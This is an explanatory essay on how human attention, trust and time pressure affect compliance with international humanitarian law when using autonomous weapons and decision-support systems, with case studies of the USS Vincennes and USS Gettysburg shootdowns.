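# Human factors in the use of autonomous weapons and compliance with international humanitarian law

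## What autonomous weapons are, and what the law asks of those who use them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It places duties on people, who must check that a target is lawful, weigh the likely harm to civilians, and stop an attack that turns out to be wrong. Human factors research studies how well people do such work alongside machines, including how long they can pay attention, how much they understand of what the machine is doing, and when they trust it too much or too little. These limits affect compliance with the law because a person who has only a few seconds and a symbol on a screen may not be able to tell that a target is civilian.

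Most of the duties come from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Additional Protocol I* does not mention autonomous weapons, but states have since agreed that existing law applies to them.

### Weapons that select, software that proposes

States have not agreed on a definition. Two papers with the main title *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* use roughly the definition above. One is a study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the other is a position paper by the ICRC (2026).

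After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal. The weapon compares the measurement with a stored "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, and applies force when the two match. The user therefore does not choose the specific object the weapon strikes, or the exact time and place.

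A weapon can meet the ICRC's definition without using artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do the rapid-fire guns that ships use against incoming missiles, at least in some of their modes. So do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive on. The Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars in this way from the early 1990s. The definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as a drone that navigates by itself or a missile that homes in on a target a person has chosen.

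A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions, which a human then approves or rejects. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such tools as combining satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds or mobile phone signals into analyses and recommendations. With decision support, a person makes a judgement after the machine has found a target, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon makes a judgement before the machine finds one. Both arrangements can go wrong through inattention or misplaced trust, but at different moments.

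### Approving, supervising, setting limits

A person can have one of three roles in an attack by a machine. With a "human in the loop", the machine attacks only after someone approves. In supervised operation, or "human on the loop", it attacks unless someone stops it. In the third role, a person sets limits before activation (the type of target, the area and the duration) and then leaves the weapon to operate within them. These roles roughly match the US Department of Defense's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

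A good way to tell the modes apart is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. A weapon that needs an operator's approval will not attack if the operator is distracted, but a supervised weapon will. If all the human input came before activation, it makes no difference whether anyone pays attention afterwards, unless the weapon has a link through which someone can still recall it.

The mode of human control depends on policy as well as engineering. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. If so, the drone could attack with the operator only supervising, but the people who field it have chosen to require the operator's approval. They could reverse that choice, and outsiders can't easily tell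 which mode is in use. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its strikes.

Under the US definition, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, as well as a single target. Just Security describes a case in which reconnaissance finds such a formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it with its commander's approval. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, since the commander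 approved an attack on a formation that has broken up.

The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. It also reports that these practices are becoming less restrictive. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor.

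### One attack from planning to impact

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar on the edge of a town. The staff propose either a remotely piloted drone, which would watch the site and fire when its crew approves the shot, or a loitering munition, which would circle the district for three hours and dive on any emitter that matches its target profile.

Before an attack begins, Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon it to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as that given to hospitals. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances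 ruling at the time".

An enemy military radar is a military objective by nature, but a civilian truck carrying soldiers to the front is one only while it is doing so. The drone crew can check one object at one place, whereas the person who activates the loitering munition has no particular object to check and has to judge what else in the district might trigger the weapon during those three hours. That may be manageable when the intended target is a radar. The ICRC contrasts a target profile for enemy submarines, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which civilians fleeing in similar trucks could match.

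Article 57(2)(a)(ii) also requires the planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack, so as to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. In the example, this covers the size of the warhead, the hour of the attack, and the choice between the piloted drone and the loitering munition. The ICRC thinks the rule may require the drone if using it is feasible and would let its crew hold fire when civilians appear.

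The planners must also apply the proportionality rule in Article 57(2)(a)(iii), which requires them to refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This requires a forecast, for which nobody has a formula. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as those that follow from damage to a city's infrastructure. The loitering munition makes the forecast harder because the radar is mobile and may be next to a block of flats in the second hour.

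There is a long-running dispute about how broadly planners may assess military advantage. Several states, including the United States, hold that planners should consider the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this for autonomous munitions sent against radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system, provided the assault is a finite event with defined limits. Strikes that are not connected in this way must be justified individually.

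When planning an attack, attackers must also choose the target that endangers civilians least if several would yield a similar advantage (Article 57(3)). They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it (Article 57(2)(c)).

Article 57(2)(b) still applies once the weapon is in the air. It provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. For human factors, this is probably the most important sentence in the treaty. The duty begins only when something becomes apparent to a person, who must be watching, have the relevant information and understand it. The drone crew may see a family walk up to the radar. The loitering munition's operators can see the family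 and call off the attack only if the munition sends back pictures and accepts commands.

The ICRC does not accept that the duty to cancel then never arises, though the law could be read literally to mean this. It holds that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own, and that designers should let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, or else build in a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it.

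The ICRC treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when the weapon is activated. It concludes that the user must judge every possible strike at that point, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It acknowledges that other views exist. If the ICRC is right, the legal judgement becomes harder as the mission gets longer. For example, the user of a weapon that loiters for three hours in search of radars would have to forecast who will be near any matching radar during that time.

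Doubt can arise at any of these steps, and the treaty sets a default for it. Under Article 50(1), a person whose civilian status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) is narrower and covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using such an object for military action.

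Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. A person who is unsure can look again, but a target profile yields only a match or no match, so whoever sets the threshold decides in advance how much doubt to accept. People are the hardest targets to classify because a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may produce sensor readings close to those of a soldier about to shoot, though the law protects only the one surrendering. This is one reason the ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

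### Who carries each duty, and what "feasible" means

The drafters specified who bears some of these duties but not others. Verification, choice of means and proportionality bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", while the duty to cancel or suspend an attack is written in the passive voice, with no one specified. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) sensibly read the duty to take precautions as falling on those who have the authority and the practical ability to take them. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a given level of command, but the speaker saw no reason to read that limit into the text.

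On the speaker's reading, the operator who supervises an autonomous weapon has the duty to cancel an attack, even if she neither planned it nor decided on it, because she is able to stop it. It follows that a superior who withholds that authority from her shifts the duty to someone else, who may see less. With decision support, an officer who approves a target from a list decides on that attack in the full sense and must verify the target fully, even if the approval takes a moment. Boulanin and colleagues observe that it remains open how several people's contributions combine when none of them made the whole decision.

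The text of Article 57 applies "feasible" to two duties, verifying the target and choosing means and methods that limit harm. The ICRC also applies it to the duties to assess proportionality and to cancel or suspend an attack. Later weapons treaties define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. Commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them, and they are not judged in hindsight. Quéguiner considers these rules clear standards of conduct, despite flexible wording that allows for human error.

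The law requires only precautions that are practically possible, but the ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse omitting one. In its view, assessing what was feasible includes considering precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon or method. Otherwise, an armed force could reduce its duties by buying faster weapons. If an operator had only four seconds, a careful check was not practically possible, and one might say that the law did not require it.

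This reading of Article 57 seems right, because the article also regulates the choice of means. It shifts part of the scrutiny from the operator who had four seconds to act to the people who decided that four seconds was enough. But where no slower weapon could have done the job, such as against a missile about to hit a ship, the short time is part of the situation.

### What binds states outside the treaty

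The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and Israel never joined, so the treaty does not bind either state. Customary law, which consists of rules that arise from the general practice of states accepted as law, does bind them, and most of the rules on attacks exist in both the treaty and customary law. In its online casebook, the ICRC notes that the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply in civil wars and other non-international conflicts as well as in wars between states.

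The ICRC keeps a numbered list of rules that it regards as custom, and its position paper pairs them with the articles of the Protocol:

| Duty | Article | Bearer named in the text | Customary rule (ICRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 57(1) | none | 15 |
| Verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | those who plan or decide | 16 |
| Choose means and methods that limit harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | those who plan or decide | 17 |
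| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | 57(2)(a)(iii) | those who plan or decide | 14, 18 |
| Cancel or suspend | 57(2)(b) | none | 19 |
| Give effective warning | 57(2)(c) | none | 20 |
| Prefer the target least dangerous to civilians | 57(3) | none | 21 |
| Treat a person as civilian in doubt | 50(1) | none | 6 |
| Presume civilian use of an object in doubt | 52(3) | none | 10 |

For the last two rows, the ICRC's account of customary law is less strict than the treaty. In case of doubt, custom requires someone to assess whether there are sufficient indications to warrant an attack, while the Protocol requires an outright presumption of civilian status. Until 2023, the US *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no such legal presumption, on the ground that it might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix with civilians.

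In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this. Its manual now requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, and it presents this rule as the department's view of customary international law. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a senior legal adviser to the US Army welcomed the change but added that no serious commentator thinks customary law imposes the presumption whenever there is any doubt.

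The same revision added a section to the manual on the obligation to take feasible precautions to verify targets. The United States therefore accepts that it has a legal obligation on verification, the duty that software affects most directly. The Department of Defense added that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. It is unclear from that phrase how far this applies when a machine has made most of the assessment.

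### Duties that exist before and around the attack

Some obligations apply before any particular target is chosen. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider the normal or expected manner and circumstances of use, and to repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon functions. Machine learning may cause such a change without anyone rewriting the code. The ICRC also extends the idea of review to decision-support software that affects how armed forces use their weapons.

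A weapon's expected manner of use surely includes how its crew will operate it. A reviewer who approves a supervised weapon because an operator can stop it is assuming that the operator will notice a problem in time to act. Whether real operators do so is a factual question that the reviewer cannot settle from the weapon's technical specification.

Article 82 obliges states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the law and on what legal instruction the forces should receive. The advisers do not decide whether to attack, and the article does not require one to be present for each attack, which limits what they can do about a weapon that fires in seconds. Most of their influence has to come earlier, through planning, rules of engagement and training.

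Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Commanders must make sure, according to their level of responsibility, that their subordinates know their obligations. A commander who is aware that a breach is coming has to take the steps needed to prevent it. The article speaks of members of the armed forces "and other persons", so it reaches the people who configure, activate and supervise a weapon, and the weapon only through them. (Criminal liability of superiors builds on this duty, but has conditions of its own.)

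These three articles vary more in their standing as customary law. The ICRC presents Article 36 as binding on states party to the Protocol and recommends that all other states review weapons too, to keep their forces within the law. Its list of customary rules does include the provision of legal advisers (Rule 141) and the responsibility of superiors for war crimes they failed to prevent or punish (Rule 153). Rule 153 partly overlaps with Article 87.

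### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the rule on weapon reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It proposed that international law should require such control over every individual attack. The idea appealed to diplomats, who had got stuck on where automation ends and autonomy begins, because they could now discuss what people ought to be able to do, whatever the weapon.

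It spread quickly, partly because it was vague. By the time of the ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), government experts broadly agreed that humans must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but were much less clear about anything beyond that. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" and said in 2016 that it had deliberately left the standard flexible because the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

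Critics have a point when they say that a standard everyone can accept may exclude nothing. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. A useful standard of meaningful control needs conditions that someone can check. Four recur in one form or another: control is meaningful if the people who exercise it have the information, understanding, time and authority to change the outcome. If any one is missing, the others do not help much; an operator with perfect information but no authority, for example, cannot change the outcome.

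Another question is when humans must exercise control. A commander who sets the target type, area and duration before launch exercises some control. *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, a site for military professionals, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that designers may have to keep autonomous systems at human speed to make such control possible. The article draws on a 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, which treated limits on the weapon's use as one of several kinds of control that armed forces need to combine.

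Experts disagree about whether IHL already requires a human to make these judgements. Boulanin and colleagues trace the disagreement to two views of the law's purpose. On the first view, IHL regulates effects, so an armed force may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, IHL also requires humans to evaluate and judge, so a lawful result produced by a machine would not be enough.

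The ICRC takes the second view. It argues that states are abstractions that can apply the law only through people, and that the precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On this view, a machine may do technical tasks, but a human must determine whether an attack is lawful. Some military lawyers reply that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it. They argue that if a weapon could one day verify targets and estimate civilian harm as well as a trained officer, the article would not forbid relying on it.

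The treaty's wording favors the ICRC's position on responsibility, because it addresses people, and a weapon cannot owe a duty. The wording is less helpful on method. A planner who must do everything feasible to verify a target may use binoculars or software, and the treaty does not define the point at which relying on a tool means abandoning that duty. The ICRC seems to recognize this difficulty too. It says that existing law does not hold all the answers, and since 2021 it has campaigned for a new treaty with specific limits on targets, duration, area and supervision. Its legal opinions deserve weight, but it is a party to the debate.

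The effects-based view also faces a practical objection that does not depend on the wording. Image-recognition systems make mistakes that no person would make. Researchers have deliberately tricked them into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A machine that performs better on average than human soldiers could still make a gross error where any attentive person would have held fire, and the rules of proportionality and distinction apply to each attack, not to average performance.

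The two camps differ less in practice than they seem to. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that lawful use requires someone to be able to reliably foresee the weapon's effects, manage its operation within the rules, and trace what happened back to the people responsible. Even someone who cares only about effects needs users who understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to predict what it will do.

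### Terms for how people perform with machines

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Its two forms are following wrong advice and missing what the machine did not flag. In its submission on military AI, the ICRC warns that this tendency is especially strong under pressure and can reduce the person who approves an attack to a "human rubber stamp". Such a person follows the approval procedure without doing the verification that Article 57 requires.

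*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. It can also lead to civilian deaths, for instance if an officer overrides a correct warning that a building is occupied. The goal is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on the system as much as its accuracy in the current conditions justifies. A system that performed well in the desert may do badly in a city or against an enemy who has learned to deceive it, so users need to adjust their trust as conditions change.

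A supervisor's problem is often fading attention rather than misplaced trust. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. This matters in supervised operation, where the operator may watch the weapon behave correctly for hours before the one engagement she should stop.

To stop it she also needs *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. An operator who turns back to the screen after a lapse in attention may see the symbol at once but still need time to work out what it stands for and where it will be in half a minute, while the weapon continues the attack.

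## Two warship shootdowns, 1988 and 2024: deciding in minutes

In July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 the crew of another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook two US Navy jets over the Red Sea for enemy missiles and hit one of them. Both ships carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers track many objects at once and guide missiles to them. In both cases Aegis served as decision support, not as an autonomous weapon. It displayed the objects it tracked, the crew judged what they were, and the captain decided to fire.

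The best evidence on the Vincennes comes from the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second the data Aegis had on the aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The US military was investigating itself, and Fogarty had no flight recorder, wreckage or other evidence from Iran. But the tapes contradict the crew's testimony on the most important points, so they are hard to dismiss as a cover story.

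### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iranian small boats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter that morning, and the ship opened fire on them at 0643 Greenwich time. Four minutes later, while the crew was still fighting the boats, Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft share.

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, but both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent a Mode III code, 6760, for the whole flight.

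| Time | What the ship's system held | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 nautical miles away, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The crew challenges a different aircraft, an Iranian patrol plane, which answers |
| 0649 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning to the airliner |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 fighter |
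| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles; he agrees but wants warnings first |
| 0652 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire at 20 miles; warnings continue |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | An operator reports falling altitude; the captain decides to fire around the end of this minute |
| 0654 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Two missiles leave the ship and meet the airliner at 13,500 feet |

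The F-14 report probably resulted from awkwardly designed equipment. The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the window in which his device picked up transponder replies stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the device could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the window follow the symbol.

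No one has explained the altitude reports as clearly. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing steadily. Three other members of the watch supported him, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

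Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The crew's version also became the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Fogarty's findings with the earlier account by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor.

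### What Aegis could identify

Writers often use the 1988 shootdown as an example of people rejecting a machine that was right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites it as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

The U.S. Department of Defense report does not support this. Aegis had the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, course and Mode III code, none of which shows an aircraft's type. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crowe pointed out in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that doing so still required human judgement.

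Code 6760 suggested a civilian flight but did not prove it, because US ships had seen Iranian military aircraft use every transponder mode and sometimes follow commercial routes. The steady climb was better evidence, and Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. The ship's system had the correct data, but the people advising Captain Rogers gave him wrong numbers. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the system's data alone, which is a weaker claim than the one Kahn and colleagues make.

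The crew also probably did not distrust the machine in general, since they accepted one of its readings, the momentary Mode II code, without much question. An operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display that the senior officers watched, where a human guess looked as authoritative as radar data. That display could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to read it from a small text read-out on his own console.

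### Stress, expectation and pattern matching

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why trained people had reported the opposite of what their screens displayed. They proposed "scenario fulfillment," in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The petty officer had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking, and a climb did not fit an attack. He testified that he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the command team of the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

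The diagnosis is plausible, but the two doctors arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Fogarty also listed more ordinary explanations. The petty officer may have called out ranges, which were falling, and his listeners may have taken them for altitudes. Or he may have swapped the two numbers when reading his screen. More than one of these explanations could be true, since a man who expects a dive is less likely to notice that he is reading the wrong line.

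His expectation was reasonable. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas while American and Iranian forces fought nearby. Iran had since moved F-14s there, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, 125 of them Iranian military aircraft and only two of them airliners. A sailor judging from these challenges would have concluded that any aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week.

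Experts in many fields decide this way. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders before naval officers, found that experienced people under time pressure seldom compare options. They recognise a familiar kind of situation and know from that what to expect and what to do. This is fast and usually works, but it fails when two kinds of situation look alike at first. During a sea fight, an airliner leaving an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft looks much like a fighter joining the battle.

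A familiar pattern can also make contrary evidence seem to fit it. The aircraft did not answer warnings, which was consistent with an attack. It was three to four miles off the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway, and Rogers had seen airliners keep to the middle. It gave off no detectable radar signal, but a fighter can fly with its radar off. None of this was strong evidence, and some of it was just as likely if the aircraft was an airliner with a busy pilot.

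The crew's attention also narrowed. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and to keep the other pointed at the boats, the crew turned the ship so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and left the air picture to one officer, whom he had seated beside him for operations in the Gulf. This officer also had to describe both fights by radio to the task force commander. The reorganisation had left a less experienced man in the post normally responsible for double-checking reports about aircraft.

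The adviser beside Rogers could have seen the aircraft's true altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable: "I had no reason to doubt them." Another officer saw the aircraft rising, jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

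On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, crew members judged the same aircraft to be an airliner carrying pilgrims. Their captain did not consider it a threat, partly because of its course and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The crew of Sides had an easier problem, because their ship was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Even so, when the watch reported a pilgrim flight, the officer who received the report did not remember hearing it.

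### The Navy studies its own decisions

Fogarty recommended research into stress on the crews of modern warships. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how people perform at peak load, and Crowe asked for displays that would separate crucial information from the rest. The Navy responded with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that ran through most of the 1990s.

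TADMUS researchers put teams through simulated air-defence scenarios full of ambiguous aircraft. They scored whether each team judged the aircraft correctly and how well its members shared information, backed each other up and corrected mistakes. Some researchers worked on training in which teams reviewed their own performance and practised volunteering information before anyone asked for it. Others built an experimental display that plotted an aircraft's history, including its altitude, and showed the evidence for and against the current assessment.

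Both ideas apply directly to the Vincennes. A plotted climb is much harder to misread than a changing number, and a list of contrary evidence gives a lone dissenter some support. Trained teams generally did better in the simulator than untrained ones, and the display also helped officers. The Navy adopted parts of the training. However, a simulator cannot show how much of the benefit would remain after months of deployment or when facing real missiles, and the display depends on sound data.

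### The Red Sea, December 2024

The data on the cruiser Gettysburg were not sound. The ship commanded air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. On 21 December 2024 the carrier's aircraft struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group's ships and aircraft spent several hours defending against them.

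Late that night, F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, early on 22 December in the Red Sea, the Gettysburg fired at one of them, and about a minute later it fired at a second. The first crew assumed that the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

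The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors who see a mistake coming speak up and keep speaking up.

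Several ways of recognising a friendly aircraft had failed or weakened that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The cruiser's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which queries transponders, had broken down repeatedly during the deployment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew tagged the two jets as "unknown".

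The people at the consoles did not know that the IFF was down. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had taken over while the jets were on their way back. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. An aircraft that sends no friendly reply looks like an enemy to an operator who believes the IFF works, even though the missing reply means nothing when the system is down.

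Calibrated trust would therefore have required the Vincennes's officers to rely more on their altitude read-outs and the Gettysburg's crew to rely less on the absence of a friendly reply. Telling crews to trust or distrust Aegis in general would have helped on one ship and done harm on the other. Crews need to know which parts of the system are working at the moment, and on the Gettysburg that information was lost at a change of shift.

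Other people saw the mistake quickly. At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Based on the published timings, he and his staff would have had about a minute to understand the warning and overrule the cruiser.

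The evidence on fatigue is thin. The investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's grasp of events, and Business Insider reported that tiredness may have contributed. There is firmer evidence of fatigue among sailors who cut corners on maintenance before a different accident on that deployment.

There is much stronger evidence about training. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, had reached the Red Sea three days before the shootdown, and took no part in planning that day's strike. A strike group official complained that even their joint exercises had consisted of working through a list, with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem behind the IFF fault existed across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more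 than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

### Friendly fire and the law

Firing on one's own side is not in itself a breach of IHL. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", and the rules on targeting mainly protect civilians and people out of the fight, such as the wounded and those who surrender. The two aviators in the Super Hornet belonged to neither group. The rules that prohibited the Gettysburg from firing on them were their own navy's orders and disciplinary law.

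The Gettysburg's crew made the kind of error that also kills civilians. They fired because an unidentified object seemed to fit a threat they expected, as the Vincennes's crew had done, and as US Patriot missile crews did in Iraq in 2003. If a ship's crew cannot recognise an aircraft from its own carrier, whose flight plans its own side wrote, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a civilian airliner. Friendly-fire investigations are therefore useful evidence about the risk to civilians. Armed forces also have strong motives to find out why they shot at themselves, and they know exactly what the target was.

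### Testing both ships against the duty to verify

Whether IHL governed the Vincennes's shot is debatable, because the Navy treated it as self-defence under its rules of engagement. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, but the two governments settled in 1996 and no court ruled on the question. If IHL did apply, Rogers had to do everything feasible to verify that the aircraft was a military objective.

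No American fighter was in a position to identify the aircraft visually, and US ships had too few civilian-band radios to monitor the emergency frequency and talk to air traffic control at the same time. The crew checked the airline schedule, but the flight was late. They also sent repeated warnings, but Fogarty found it unclear which aircraft the warnings addressed, and he thought the pilot, busy with his climb, probably wasn't listening.

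Even in those minutes, the crew could have read the altitude off a console. The reviewers disagreed about whether a correct reading would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. Rogers called altitude one piece of information among many. However, Crist's review records that Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because the electronic evidence did not match a fighter, so a correct altitude might also have stopped him from firing.

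Rogers might also have waited longer. He believed that an F-14 could carry Iran's missiles with a range of 13 miles, in which case he was already in danger. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles, a figure included in the ship's intelligence.

Crowe defended the decision by arguing that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". Additional Protocol I sets the opposite default, a presumption of civilian status, but it did not bind the United States in 1988. A captain who may be seconds from a missile strike cannot wait for certainty under any rule. But starting from "assumed enemy" left it to the people aboard the aircraft to show that it was not hostile, and they probably did not know they were being challenged.

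The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain more strictly. In 1988 Fogarty judged Rogers on the information his team gave him and concluded that he had acted prudently. He recommended no discipline for anyone, and the secretary of defense withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air-warfare adviser. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision to fire on all the information available to the captain and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025.

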